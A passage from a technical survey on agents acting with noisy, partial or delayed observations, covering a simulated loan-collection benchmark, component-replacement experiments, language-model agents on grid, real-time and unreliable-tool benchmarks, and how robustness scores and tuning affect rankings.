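The task is to collect overdue loans. Each month, a system decides how to contact each borrower (not at all, or by SMS, WhatsApp or phone) and what discount to offer for settling the debt, from nothing to half the balance. Its score is the expected cash from each borrower's first repayment within six months, after discounts and contact costs.

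### The borrower and the reading

Each borrower has a hidden state z_t, a list of six numbers that changes every month:

z_(t+1) = A Q z_t + b w + η_t

The matrix A shrinks the state, so old influences fade. A contact pushes the state in a fixed direction b with intensity w, which is 1 for a phone call, 0.4 for SMS or WhatsApp, and 0 for no contact. The term η_t is process noise, and Q is a rotation that lets contacts affect one another.

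The system sees only a two-number reading:

o_t = C z_t + ε_t

Each of the two numbers is a fixed mixture of the six hidden ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. One month's readings can't determine all six hidden numbers, though readings from several months narrow them down. Even without noise, determining them would take at least three months.

The chance of repayment depends on the public details of the account, the discount, the borrower's fatigue from earlier contacts, the hidden state and some hidden traits. Their effects add up on the log-odds scale, so an effect of +1 would raise a monthly chance of 3.8% to 9.7%. The hidden state has a different effect for each contact channel, so a borrower who ignores messages may respond to a call.

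The hidden traits are the borrower's resilience, difficulty in making payments and ease of contact, together with economic stress in the region. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion simulator with corresponding traits. In both simulators the traits also influenced whom the lender contacted, which makes the records misleading. If the lender mostly phones people who struggle to pay, phone calls look less effective than they are. In the companion study, estimates from such records undervalued a policy of field visits by about a fifth. Estimates based only on randomly chosen contacts avoided this error but had intervals about three times as wide. In DECODE, about 3% of the recorded actions are random, and the main systems use only those to learn the effect of contacting someone.

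### Memory and process noise

The tester can adjust two quantities. The first, the memory parameter δ, sets how far a contact rotates the existing state. With δ = 0 there is no rotation, and the effects of two phone calls add up. With rotation, the effect of a call depends on all the earlier ones. For example, if the rotation were half a turn, a second call would reverse the effect of the first and then add its own, so a borrower whose state started at zero would be back at zero, ignoring the monthly shrinking.

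The second quantity, σ, is the standard deviation of the process noise in each of the six numbers. Because the state shrinks every month, old shocks fade and the total uncertainty from the noise levels off.

Prado and colleagues released five environments:

| Environment | Memory, δ | Process noise, σ | Monthly base rate of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |
| Mem-0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.8% |
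| Mem-4 | 4 | 0 | 2.6% |
| Noise-0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.8% |
| Noise-0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2% |

The readings are equally noisy in all five. In Base, therefore, the borrower's state moves predictably but the system still can't see it clearly.

### Planning one month or six months ahead

With 4 channels and 21 discount levels, each loan has about 351 billion possible six-month plans. But discounts don't affect the hidden state, so without process noise a computer can try all 4,096 sequences of channels and work out the best discounts for each. This gives the exact optimum for a planner that knows the hidden state and traits. Scores on Base are percentages of that optimum.

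Most of the trained systems use gradient-boosted trees, a predictor made of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The trees predict the chance of repayment, and a search uses the predictions to choose a plan. The system carries out the first month of the plan and then plans again. On 4,000 loans, the scores were:

| System | Planning one month ahead | Planning six months ahead |
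|---|---|---|
| Trees with six months of past readings and contacts | 67.8 | 84.4 |
| Trees with the current reading only | 65.6 | 80.7 |
| Recurrent network with the full history | not tested | 82.3 |
| Trees that predict cash directly | 66.3 | not tested |
| Fixed rules written by a language model | 64.7 | not tested |
| Planner with the true state and traits | 76.1 | 100 |

Random choices scored 29.1. Planning six months ahead instead of one added 16.6 points for the trees with a history and 15.1 for those without, while the history added less than 4 points. Although they worked from noisy readings, both six-month versions outscored the planner that knew the true state but looked only one month ahead.

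Prado and colleagues chose Base partly because planning ahead matters there. Among other conditions, they required the exact optimum to beat the best one-month policy by 15 to 40 points. The result therefore doesn't show that planning usually matters more than information. The tree systems also used the simulator's own rules for contact fatigue, cash and the chance that the lender writes off a loan, so they planned with a partly correct model.

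The best system was still 15.6 points below the optimum. Some of that gap is an information penalty, but Prado and colleagues didn't calculate the best policy for an agent that sees only the readings, so it's unknown how much of the gap a better system could close.

The researchers trained each system once, on one simulated population, and tested it only on Base. Their confidence intervals reflect differences between loans, not between training runs. They also didn't test any reinforcement-learning method that learns the long-term value of actions from the records, so we can infer little from the scores about how such agents would cope with the readings.

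### Replacing one input at a time

To look for the source of the gap, Prado and colleagues replaced parts of the best system with correct versions. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues had used a similar method in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) to study a program that wrote captions for photographs. One part of the program listed the objects in the picture, another wrote sentences, and a third picked the best sentence. Human workers corrected the output of one part, and the rest of the program continued from there. Correcting the list of objects improved the results by 18%, correcting the sentences by 3%, and correcting the choice of sentence by 27%. The program's designers had expected the list of objects to matter more than the choice of sentence.

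A gain from such a replacement shows that the old part was limiting the system as it stood. If nothing changes, the part may still matter, because a later part may not be using its output. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) therefore records this result as "unresolved" and notes that some repairs help only when made together.

In DECODE, the team made four changes in order, keeping each one as they added the next:

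| Change | Score afterwards | Effect of the change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.40 | | |
| Calculate contact fatigue exactly for each plan | 83.65 | −0.75 | −1.18 to −0.34 |
| Replace past readings with a Kalman filter's belief | 82.97 | −0.68 | −1.60 to +0.22 |
| Update that belief along each plan | 78.14 | −4.83 | −6.29 to −3.43 |
| Use the true repayment formula and hidden traits | 93.75 | +15.61 | +14.14 to +17.16 |

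The first three changes gave the system more accurate inputs but together lowered its score by 6.3 points. The last change raised it by 15.6 points, for a net gain of 9.35. The 15.6-point gain happens to be close to the system's original distance from the optimum, but it starts from the lower score that followed the first three changes.

The last step also changes two things at once, replacing the fitted repayment model with a better formula and revealing traits that no trained system can see. A review of similar experiments, *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), points out that a gain from a whole package can justify using the package even if nobody knows which part helped. Here the package isn't available outside the simulator, so a developer would need to know how much of the gain came from the better formula alone.

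### How better information can hurt

The boat with a biased sensor shows that an accurate input can make an agent perform worse. Once the agent has learned to subtract the 2-metre offset, installing an accurate sensor raises the average cost from 1 to 5. If a tester then replaces the policy with one that uses the reading uncorrected, the average cost falls back to 1.

In this order, the new sensor appears to do harm and the new policy appears to gain 4. If the tester replaces the policy first, the new policy appears to do harm and the new sensor appears to produce the gain. Neither original part was faulty when used with the other, and replacing both gains nothing. The 15.6 points in DECODE also depend on the order of the changes, so they don't measure the share of the initial gap that the repayment model caused.

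The largest loss in DECODE came from updating the belief about the borrower's state along each plan. Before that change, the search kept this belief fixed for all six months. Afterwards it predicted how each sequence of contacts would change the state, which should be more realistic. The loss may have occurred because the search picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so it favours plans whose value the repayment model overestimates. Letting the predicted state change gives the search more ways to find such errors, including in combinations of states and contacts that rarely appear in the records.

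A separate experiment fits this explanation. Giving the system the true formula for how borrowers respond to contact, while keeping the state information fixed, raised the score by 6.7 points. Tracking the effect of that formula from month to month added another 3.3 points. Looking further ahead helped with the true formula but hurt with the fitted one, although the two experiments also differed in other inputs.

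This is consistent with the classical rule that free information can't hurt a decision maker. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that the rule assumes the decision maker can ignore what it learns. A fitted system generally can't, because it puts whatever it receives into the same calculation as before.

A fixed rule can also do worse with better information even if it wasn't fitted to a particular error. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) gives an example with three deteriorating components, each in good, damaged or severely damaged condition. The rule was to repair a component whenever an inspection showed severe damage. The lifetime cost was 665.09 with inspections that were right 96% of the time and 665.94 with perfect inspections. The difference is tiny but larger than the simulation error.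 A likely reason is that false alarms sometimes led to a component being repaired early when it was already damaged. Better inspections could never raise the cost under the best possible policy.

Retraining the later parts of a system doesn't always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a program that estimates distances from a pair of camera images and then uses them to detect cars. A new version of the distance estimator reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the car detector's precision score fell from 39.9 to 38.8, even after the team retrained the detector. The new estimator was better at short distances but worse at long ones, and most of the cars were far away.

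With the true distances, the same kind of detector scored 68.1. Replacing a part with a perfect version can therefore produce a large gain even when a real but partial improvement to that part makes the system worse. Likewise, the gain from using the true repayment formula in DECODE doesn't guarantee that a somewhat more accurate fitted model would help.

### Better predictions and better decisions

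In the car example, the average error counted every distance, but the detector depended mostly on the long ones. The same problem arises whenever a system acts on a prediction. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates it with two roads, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on a measure x of the weather and traffic. A driver should switch roads at about x = 1. The line that best fits the cost data puts the switch at x = 4, so the driver takes the wrong road for every value in between. A line that fits the data much worse puts the switch in the right place. An error affects the decision only if it moves the second road's predicted cost from one side of 1 to the other.

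In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this with an agent that has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The agent plans with a model that predicts the next state, and the team added errors to those predictions. Two of the models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent succeeded 97% of the time with the one whose errors affected only irrelevant details, such as the position of a decoy object, and 37% of the time with the one whose errors mostly affected things the agent needed to know. Over 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error in the relevant details.

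Reinforcement-learning researchers have called this problem "objective mismatch" since at least 2020, when *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* described models trained for accuracy and then used to maximise reward.

Prado and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to improve their best system. Using recent readings and contacts, a linear model that treated each channel separately explained 56% of the variance in the hidden state's contribution to repayment, compared with 6% for a single model of all the channels. But when they built a repayment predictor on this pattern, the system's score fell by 1.7 points. The linear model had learned from the hidden contribution itself, while the system had only repayments to learn from. Extending the tree system's history from 6 months to 11 raised its score by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

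Even correct monthly predictions can give a wrong value for a plan. Suppose half of a group of borrowers have a 0.6 probability of repaying each month, the other half have a 0.2 probability, and the system can't tell them apart. The average probability for the first month is 0.4. Treating the months as independent gives a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 that a borrower repays within two months. The true probability is 0.6, because those who haven't repaid after the first month are more likely to be in the second group.

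In DECODE, a planner that used the Kalman filter's belief made this mistake when valuing its own plans on Base and overestimated them by about 11%. Prado and colleagues therefore calculate the score separately instead of relying on the planner's estimate.

### How much of the past a network can use

For the memory environments, the team measured only how well trained models predicted the log-odds of repayment after a phone call. They scored the models by R², the share of variance explained. In a trial version with δ = 4, a model that used only the current month's information scored 0.34. Adding six months of readings and contacts raised the score to 0.45, while adding the true hidden state instead raised it to 0.88.

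History also helped when δ was 0, because the readings were still partial and noisy. The gain from history was 0.13 at δ = 0, 0.18 at δ = 0.5 and 0.11 at δ = 4. A higher memory parameter therefore doesn't necessarily make history more useful to a given predictor. It makes the effects of past contacts more complicated, and a simple model may not be able to separate them.

On Mem-4, Prado and colleagues compared several memory networks with the six-month model. As a reference, they calculated the R² of a predictor that knows everything relevant except the hidden state, which it estimates with a Kalman filter. This reference was 0.298 above the six-month model. The gains over that model were:

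| Predictor | Gain in R² | Share of the 0.298 margin |
|---|---|---|
| Small GRU | −0.002 | about 0% |
| Large LSTM | 0.071 | 24% |
| Small GRU, longer training | 0.083 | 28% |
| Large GRU | 0.112 | 38% |
| Model fitted to the Kalman filter's output | 0.205 | 69% |

A small transformer did 0.090 worse than the six-month model. These results don't show which type of network is better, because the networks differed in size and training time, and several were still improving when training stopped. With longer training alone, the small GRU went from no gain to 28% of the margin. The filter also had the advantage of using the simulator's equations, which the networks had to learn from data.

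The reference isn't a true upper limit either. It assumes knowledge of the hidden traits, which the networks lack, but its filter ignores past repayments, which can reveal something about the borrower. On Base, a recurrent network slightly outscored the model fitted to the filter's output, 0.639 to 0.633.

The team also checked whether history helps to predict the outcomes of real loans. They used 20,677 periods of missed payments from mortgage data published by Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company. Adding the borrower's earlier payment record raised the AUC by 0.041, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a loan that recovers above one that doesn't. In the simulated environments they checked, the gain was only 0.010 to 0.013. The comparison is loose, since the real data contain no record of contacts and define recovery differently. The team tested only prediction, not whether any of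 these memories would lead to better choices of contact or discount.

### Re-planning when new readings arrive

A system that plans six months ahead can carry out its original plan or make a new one each month. To measure the value of re-planning, Prado and colleagues gave a planner the simulator's equations and the borrowers' traits but made it estimate the hidden state from the readings. They compared its results when it planned once with those when it updated its belief and planned again every month.

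On Base, re-planning made almost no difference, even though each new reading improved the estimate of the state. Without process noise, the first plan can already account for how the state will move, and the better estimate apparently didn't change the plan enough to matter. Re-planning added 0.57 points with process noise of 0.1 and 3.66 points with 0.2. In the simulator's currency, these gains are 9.4 (95% interval 4.3 to 14.8) and 87.1 (63.0 to 116.1) per loan.

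The points on the two noisy environments are percentages of what a planner that sees the true state every month achieves. That planner uses approximations too, so its result isn't an upper limit, unlike the optimum on Base. The results agree with the tests of delay, in which fresh readings became more valuable as the future became less predictable. They don't show how quickly the value of re-planning grows with process noise, because Noise-0.2 also has a lower base rate of repayment than Noise-0.1. Repeating the test with the same base rate in both would separate the two effects.

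## Language-model agents acting on noisy or outdated observations

In DECODE's tests, a language model wrote fixed rules in advance and took no further part. A language model can also act in the task, choosing each action after reading a description of the situation. Its performance with bad observations then depends partly on the model and partly on the program that writes the description.

### From simulator to prompt

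At each step, a program turns the observation into words or symbols, adds the goal and the permitted actions, and sends this text, the prompt, to the model. The model returns an action, which the program passes to the simulator. The model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's only memory is what the program copies into the new prompt.

The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, usually stay fixed. PPO trained for three million steps in the simulator to run as HalfCheetah, whereas a language model starts a new task with general knowledge from text and no practice. Most tests of language models therefore resemble Robust-Gymnasium's "post-training" design, in which the agent first encounters the disturbance during testing. But the prompt can supply some of what the model would otherwise have to learn through practice, such as the fact that a sensor reads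 2 metres too high, which the boat's agent learned by training with the biased sensor.

A prompt with the complete history contains everything the agent needs to form a belief. The model may still combine the readings badly, and many prompts leave out most of the history.

### A grid world with unreliable views

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five language models on a small grid in February 2026. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. The main test combines several difficulties:

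- **Noisy signals:** up to 20% noise in the visible squares produces wrong or unknown symbols, and up to 10% of moves fail.
- **Hidden contents:** up to 20% of squares stay unknown until the agent spends energy on measuring them, and some tiles follow rules that the prompt doesn't explain.
- **Changing surroundings:** hazards spread, conditions change every 25 steps, and the agent jumps to another square every 50.
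- **Drift:** every 100 steps the agent's own abilities change, so that moves may fail more often or sensing may cost more. (This isn't the slow sensor error that "drift" meant for the boat.)

Each model played 50 random maps of each size. The success rates were:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
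| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro came first on the smallest and largest grids, but Gemini 3 Flash beat it by 14 points on the middle one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that rankings change with the conditions because different strategies suit different kinds of uncertainty. With 50 maps, though, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain much of the reordering.

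GPT-5 mini needed the fewest steps on all three grids, although it won less often than the two Gemini models. It spent more of its early moves scanning and measuring, which may have reduced wandering later. But the step averages include only successful episodes, so a model that wins only on easy maps will also look efficient.

The drift probably had little effect on the successful episodes, because they lasted an average of 23 to 85 steps for the four stronger models and the first drift came at step 100.

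Even a perfect agent might not win every map. By default, a map contains only two of the three keys, so the agent has to get the third from a hidden square or a rule tile. A rule tile produces a key half the time if the agent has enough energy. On a map with two such tiles and no hidden squares, an agent that knew every rule would still fail a quarter of the time.

The prompt also limits what the agent can do about noise. The agent could detect many of the errors by comparing several views of an unchanged square, much as repeated checks of a rock help the rover in RockSample. But the prompt contains only the current 5 × 5 view, a short list of past actions, and a log of notable events with 3 × 3 views. A longer prompt that included earlier full views might therefore raise the success rate without a better model.

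Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied the noise with everything else switched off. Moderate noise seemed to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the evidence is weak because each point on the curves comes from five episodes, so a single win changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. All five models date from 2025 and have newer successors.

### Response time as delay

Like most simulators, the grid pauses while the model computes its answer. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that success rates in these simulators measure what a model decides but not whether it decides in time. A robot that waits several seconds for a command acts on an observation that is several seconds old.

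*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 138 simulated environments, 14 of which keep running while the model chooses an action. These 14 are Atari games, scenes from the shooting game Doom, driving tasks and a drone flight. During each decision, the simulator advances by the model's measured median response time and continues the previous action, so a car that was turning keeps turning.

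The table shows what this would mean in a simulator with 0.1-second steps. The response times come from the benchmark's ordinary questions, and the success rates cover 127 environments, most of which pause until the model responds.

| Model | Median response time | Steps per decision | Success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.06 s | 1 | 32.9% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 0.14 s | 1 | 16.9% |
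| Jev | 0.32 s | 3 | 17.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.28 s | 13 | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.29 s | 23 | not tested |

The Decisions API runs GPT-6 Luna but returns probabilities for the possible answers instead of text. It is nine times faster, but its success rate is 6 points lower. Only about 9 of the 127 environments run in real time, so this result doesn't show that speed is unimportant.

Chen and colleagues list separate real-time results only for Jev, a model that also returns probabilities directly. It succeeded in 70% of episodes at a roundabout and in none on a motorway, and lost at Pong by the maximum 21 points. They don't report results for the same tasks with the clock paused, so we can't tell how much delay contributed to the failures and how much poor choices did.

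In the boat example, a slow answer lowers the best possible score. Suppose the agent reads the boat's position, takes L steps to answer while the boat drifts, then makes its move and reads again. The best move cancels the position it read, so L + 1 waves have built up by the next reading, and more arrive during the next wait. A slow model has old information and also makes fewer decisions, so the average cost per step is 1 + 1.5L. With an ordinary observation delay of L steps, the best cost was 1 + L, because the agent could still act at every step.

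A model that answers in one step can therefore get its cost down to 2.5, and one that needs four steps can get down to 7. The faster model could add a random error with variance 4.5 to every move and still do as well as the slower model making no mistakes. On calm water, both could hold the boat on the mark. How much each step of delay raises the cost depends on the task, but the number of steps depends on the agent, including its hardware and network connection.

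*Gym-Anything-RT* (October 2026) measured the effect of delay on GPT-6 Astra in 100 real-time tasks by slowing the environment while leaving the model's speed unchanged. Slow responses were the main reason for failure. Even with the environment running 64 times slower, the pass rate was 18 percentage points below the rate with the environment paused. Delay may explain some of that remaining gap too, because if an answer takes a minute, about a second still passes in the task.

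### Three ways to run the clock

System1-Arena applies the same delay to every decision a given model makes. This makes episodes reproducible, but it doesn't reflect the extra time a model may take over a difficult choice.

*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) times each answer separately and advances the simulator by the corresponding number of frames. At 30 frames per second, a two-second answer advances it by 60 frames. The delay therefore varies randomly, and a busy server can lower a model's score even when the model hasn't changed.

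*Realtime-Bench* (2026) instead measures time by the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model generates. Long reasoning still takes time, but a faster computer brings no advantage. This suits comparisons of models, but someone choosing an agent for a real machine needs to know the actual response time, because the machine keeps running while a slow server responds.

With the last two clocks, an agent can partly choose its own delay by changing how long it reasons. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compared quick, lightly reasoned answers with long planning in three games. AgileThinker, which combines the two, did better than either alone as the games became harder and time shorter. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) also studies how a slow model's reasoning can improve a fast model's choices while the game continues.

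### Wrong and missing answers from tools

Many language-model agents get their observations from tools, such as a program that looks up a flight booking. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) makes calls to these tools fail or return incomplete answers, false information, misleading content or a mass of irrelevant text. It also alters what users write, for example by making their instructions vague or contradictory.

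Another language model writes the disturbances. The team adjusted that model's instructions so that the disturbances would harm a strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, then used the same instructions against every agent. The "noise" is therefore closer to disturbances chosen by an adversary than to random error.

The main results cover 25 configurations of language models, with four attempts at each task. Averaging the published success rates gives:

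| Tasks | Undisturbed | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Deliveries and other services (VitaBench) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Questions that require a search | 0.36 | 0.29 | not tested |

Wang and colleagues report an average relative loss of 20.8%, which corresponds to a fall from 0.50 to about 0.40. They conclude that agents are much more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. This difference is clear in customer service but hardly visible on VitaBench.

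The noise also changed the ranking. In customer service, Qwen3-Max with reasoning switched on scored 0.87 to GPT-5.2's 0.81 without noise, but 0.56 to 0.61 with tool noise. Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning doesn't make agents more robust, because a model may build a logical explanation around a false result. Some of their own scores are evidence against this. Tool noise lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's customer-service score by 32% without reasoning and by 22% with it.

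### Why a false answer isn't like sensor noise

Small Gaussian errors usually do little harm. If a sensor puts a boat at 3.1 metres when it is at 3, the agent's move is slightly off. A small error in a tool's output can lead a language-model agent to make a more serious mistake. If the tool gives a flight date that is one day off, the agent may book a hotel for the wrong night, which can be as harmful as if the date were a month off.

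Repeating the measurement may not help. Independent sensor errors average out, but a database with a false entry returns the same entry each time. The error then acts like a bias, and the agent needs a different source to discover it. In SweetBench, Claude Opus 5.5 could use the finger-prick meter as such a source.

As with other agents with memory, a false answer can do harm long after the agent receives it, because it stays in the prompt. For most models that Wang and colleagues tested, disturbances in the middle of a task did more harm than those at the beginning or end. The researchers suggest that by the middle, the agent relies on the context it has built up and accepts new text too readily.

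Missing information was the most harmful kind of tool noise, lowering the average score to 0.31, even though it is easier to notice because a failed call usually produces an error message. On delivery tasks, failed calls reduced GPT-5.2's score from 62.1 to 28.7, while false information reduced it to 48.6. An agent that notices the error still lacks the information it needs. Users' vague instructions are often easier to repair because a language model can guess the likely meaning from its general knowledge, but it can't guess what is in a booking system.

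These detailed figures warrant some caution because GPT-5.2's undisturbed score on delivery tasks is 62.1 in the tool-noise results and 51.0 in the user-noise results. The loss from failed calls is much larger than this 11.1-point difference, but the loss from false information is only slightly larger.

Later benchmarks also suggest that detecting and repairing errors is important. *Beyond Function Calling* (June 2026) attributed failures with unreliable tools more to unnoticed anomalies and poor recovery than to too few tool calls or too little computation. *ToolRobustBench* (August 2026) found that agents with high success rates on undisturbed tasks performed much worse when faults occurred, especially faults in the tools' output.

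### Data that leave out the failures

A tool can also mislead an agent by returning accurate results that leave out some cases. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to design a drone that survives bad weather and enemy attacks. An agent can send out 200 test drones in up to ten batches, but sees the damage only on those that return.

In one scenario, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy. A stronger antenna attracts more attacks, but it looks like the obvious improvement because most of the drones that return have broken antennas. Collecting more data from survivors doesn't remove this bias, so the agent has to change the design and compare how many drones return.

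In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest survival rate of 30 models, at 68.0%. The best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Those figures assume full knowledge of how the simulator works, which agents may not be able to learn from 200 drones, so part of the gap may be due to missing information. The agents' written explanations are stronger evidence of a problem, since only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning.

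### Trained agents and language models on the same tasks

*Agentick* (Berseth, May 2026) is a benchmark that compares language models with agents trained in the environment. It has 37 small grid tasks at four levels of difficulty. A score of 0 matches random actions, and a score of 1 matches a program written for the task. Each situation is available in five formats, including a grid of text symbols, a description in sentences and an image.

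The agents came to the tasks with very different preparation:

| Agent | What it sees | Practice on these tasks | All tasks | Memory tasks | Generalisation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, retrained | Current text grid | 250,000 example moves | 0.447 | 0.413 | 0.350 |
| GPT-5 mini | Current text grid | None | 0.309 | 0.348 | 0.437 |
| PPO | Last four images | 2 million steps per task and level | 0.287 | 0.283 | 0.163 |
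| Qwen3.5-4B | Current text grid | None | 0.228 | 0.248 | 0.327 |

GPT-5 mini's small lead over PPO doesn't show that language models are better at such tasks, because PPO had to learn from shrunken grey images what a key or a door looks like, while GPT-5 mini was given a text grid with a legend. PPO also had less training than agents get on most POBAX tasks. Raising its training from 500,000 to 2 million steps increased its score from 0.226 to 0.287, although most of its learning curves had nearly levelled off by then.

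PPO trained a separate network for each of the 148 combinations of task and difficulty, so its score shows how much an agent can learn about a task within a fixed training budget. GPT-5 mini's score shows how well its existing knowledge transfers, because it attempted all 148 without training on them. The retrained Qwen model had both its existing knowledge and examples from the reference programs, which PPO never received.

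The format and the prompt also affect scores greatly. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 with the text grid and 0.181 with sentences. When the prompt asked for an immediate answer instead of a few sentences of reasoning, its score with the text grid fell to 0.023. After retraining, the two prompts gave almost the same result, 0.447 and 0.444. A comparison with PPO that used only the immediate-answer prompt would therefore have greatly underestimated the original model.

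The language models received no history, so PPO, which received four images, had the longer memory. GPT-5 mini and the retrained Qwen model still beat PPO on the memory tasks. As in the robot tests behind POBAX, a higher score on a partially observable task doesn't prove better memory.

Agentick has one task with noisy observations, but Berseth groups it with two others under generalisation, so GPT-5 mini's high score in that category may come from the other two. Running the task with and without noise would show how much noise lowers each agent's score. Agentick also pauses the environment until the agent answers. A small network like PPO's responds in milliseconds, so a real-time version could reverse GPT-5 mini's small lead.

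## Scores, seeds and rankings when agents are compared across settings

On Agentick, GPT-5 mini's lead over PPO depended partly on how much training PPO received and on the clock being paused until an agent answered. A tester who compares agents across noise levels or delays also has to decide how to measure a disturbance, which score to use, how to tune each agent and how many times to train it. Any of these choices can change which agent ranks first.

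### Equal settings on unequal tasks

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hides most of the variation in a reading that ranges over 0.05, but hardly matters for one that ranges over 10. Settings are easier to compare if the tester divides the standard deviation of the noise by that of the clean reading. When the boat follows its best policy with clean readings, its position has a standard deviation of 1. Sensor noise with a variance of 2 has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the ratio is 1.41.

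The spread depends on the agent, though. A boat that corrects only half of each clean reading wanders further, so the same noise is only 1.22 times its spread. If the tester rescaled the noise for every agent, the worse controller would get more noise. It is better to set the scale with one stated reference policy and give every agent the same noise.

Delays need a similar conversion, from steps to time. A three-step delay lasts 24 milliseconds in a simulator with 8-millisecond steps, but 150 milliseconds in one with 50-millisecond steps. The effect of a 150-millisecond delay depends on how fast the task changes. If a weight on a light rod one metre long starts to topple, its lean grows by about 60% in 150 milliseconds. On a ten-centimetre rod, the lean more than quadruples in the same time.

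The step length also affects how much noise averages out. An agent gets 20 readings per second with 50-millisecond steps and 125 with 8-millisecond steps. If each reading has an independent error of 0.1, the average over one second has an error of about 0.022 with the longer steps and 0.009 with the shorter ones. Ouerdane and colleagues add that when a simulator approximates continuous motion, the task itself depends on the step length and the numerical method. Reports of noise and delay should therefore include the step length.

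These units make disturbances comparable in size but not in difficulty. In the Real-World RL Suite, agents learned to ignore dummy readings that were pure noise, but much smaller errors in useful readings lowered their returns.

### Which agent is more robust?

Suppose noise reduces agent A's return from 1,000 to 600 and agent B's from 700 to 560. A still scores higher with noise, but it loses 40% of its return while B loses 20%. Someone who must use one of them with the noisy sensor should choose A. The drop is more useful for deciding whether to buy a better sensor, which would gain A up to 400 points and B up to 140. The drop is a flawed measure of an agent's quality because an agent that ignores its readings and stands still loses nothing.

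The percentage also depends on which score counts as zero. If an agent that acts at random scores 550, perhaps because the task gives points just for staying upright, it is reasonable to count only the points above 550. A then falls from 450 to 50 and B from 150 to 10, so A keeps 11% of its advantage over random actions and B keeps 7%, which reverses their order.

Normalised scores use the same reference points for every agent on a given task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) explains that Atari researchers usually set a random agent's score to 0 and an average human's to 1. Normalising can't change the order of agents on a single task, but it can change the order of their averages. Suppose agent A scores 600 on a task with a maximum of 1,000 and 20 on a task with a maximum of 50, while agent B scores 560 and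 30. A has the higher average return, 310 to 295, but B has the higher average when each score is divided by the task's maximum, 0.58 to 0.50.

A curve over several disturbance levels avoids relying on one of them. Wikman and colleagues provide the data for such curves in their tests of random delays. These are the returns on Ant with queueing delays, where each agent trained and was tested at the same level of action noise:

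| Action noise | BPQL | VDPO | ACDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,717 | 3,638 | 2,593 |
| 5% | 3,074 | 2,529 | 2,898 |
| 10% | 1,680 | 1,320 | 1,942 |
| 15% | 764 | 710 | 724 |
| 20% | 123 | 335 | 307 |
| 25% | 4 | 32 | 76 |

The top-ranked agent changes four times. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since ACDA's return at 10% noise has a standard deviation of 567 between test episodes. At 5% noise, BPQL has a higher return than ACDA, but BPQL's return is 17% lower than it was without noise, while ACDA's is 12% higher.

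If each curve is reduced to its average, the ranking again depends on which levels are chosen. BPQL has the highest average over all six levels, but ACDA has the highest over the four levels from 10% upwards. An average is useful if its weights reflect how often a real machine would meet each level. Otherwise the full curve is more informative.

### What tuning makes possible

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. A tester can tune them on the clean task, separately for each disturbance, or once for all conditions. The boat's gain k, the fraction of each reading that it corrects, can stand in for a hyperparameter. Its average costs, where lower is better, are:

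| How the tester chooses k | Clean | Noise, variance 2 | Delay of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the clean task (k = 1) | 1 | 3 | no limit |
| Separately for each column | 1 | 2 | 2.39 |
| Once, for the lowest average (k ≈ 0.53) | 1.28 | 2.00 | 2.43 |

The first row shows what happens when nobody prepared for the disturbance. The second shows how well the method can do if its developers know which disturbance to expect, and the third shows how well it can do with a single default setting. Comparing one algorithm's first row with another's second would mostly measure the difference in tuning.

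A larger search also inflates the best score more. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings, training once with each, and the returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 100. The best of the 20 will look about 187 points better than it is, on average. Scores from retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds don't have this bias.

Giving agents identical settings doesn't guarantee that they were tuned equally. Wikman and colleagues gave SAC, BPQL and ACDA the same learning rates for their policies and critics. But ACDA also has a model of the robot, which has different settings for robots that move in two and three dimensions. ACDA performed poorly until the team changed a component of the model's network. The delay that BPQL and VDPO assume is another setting to tune, and ACDA's lead shrank when the team tried several values for that delay.

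### Training runs and test episodes

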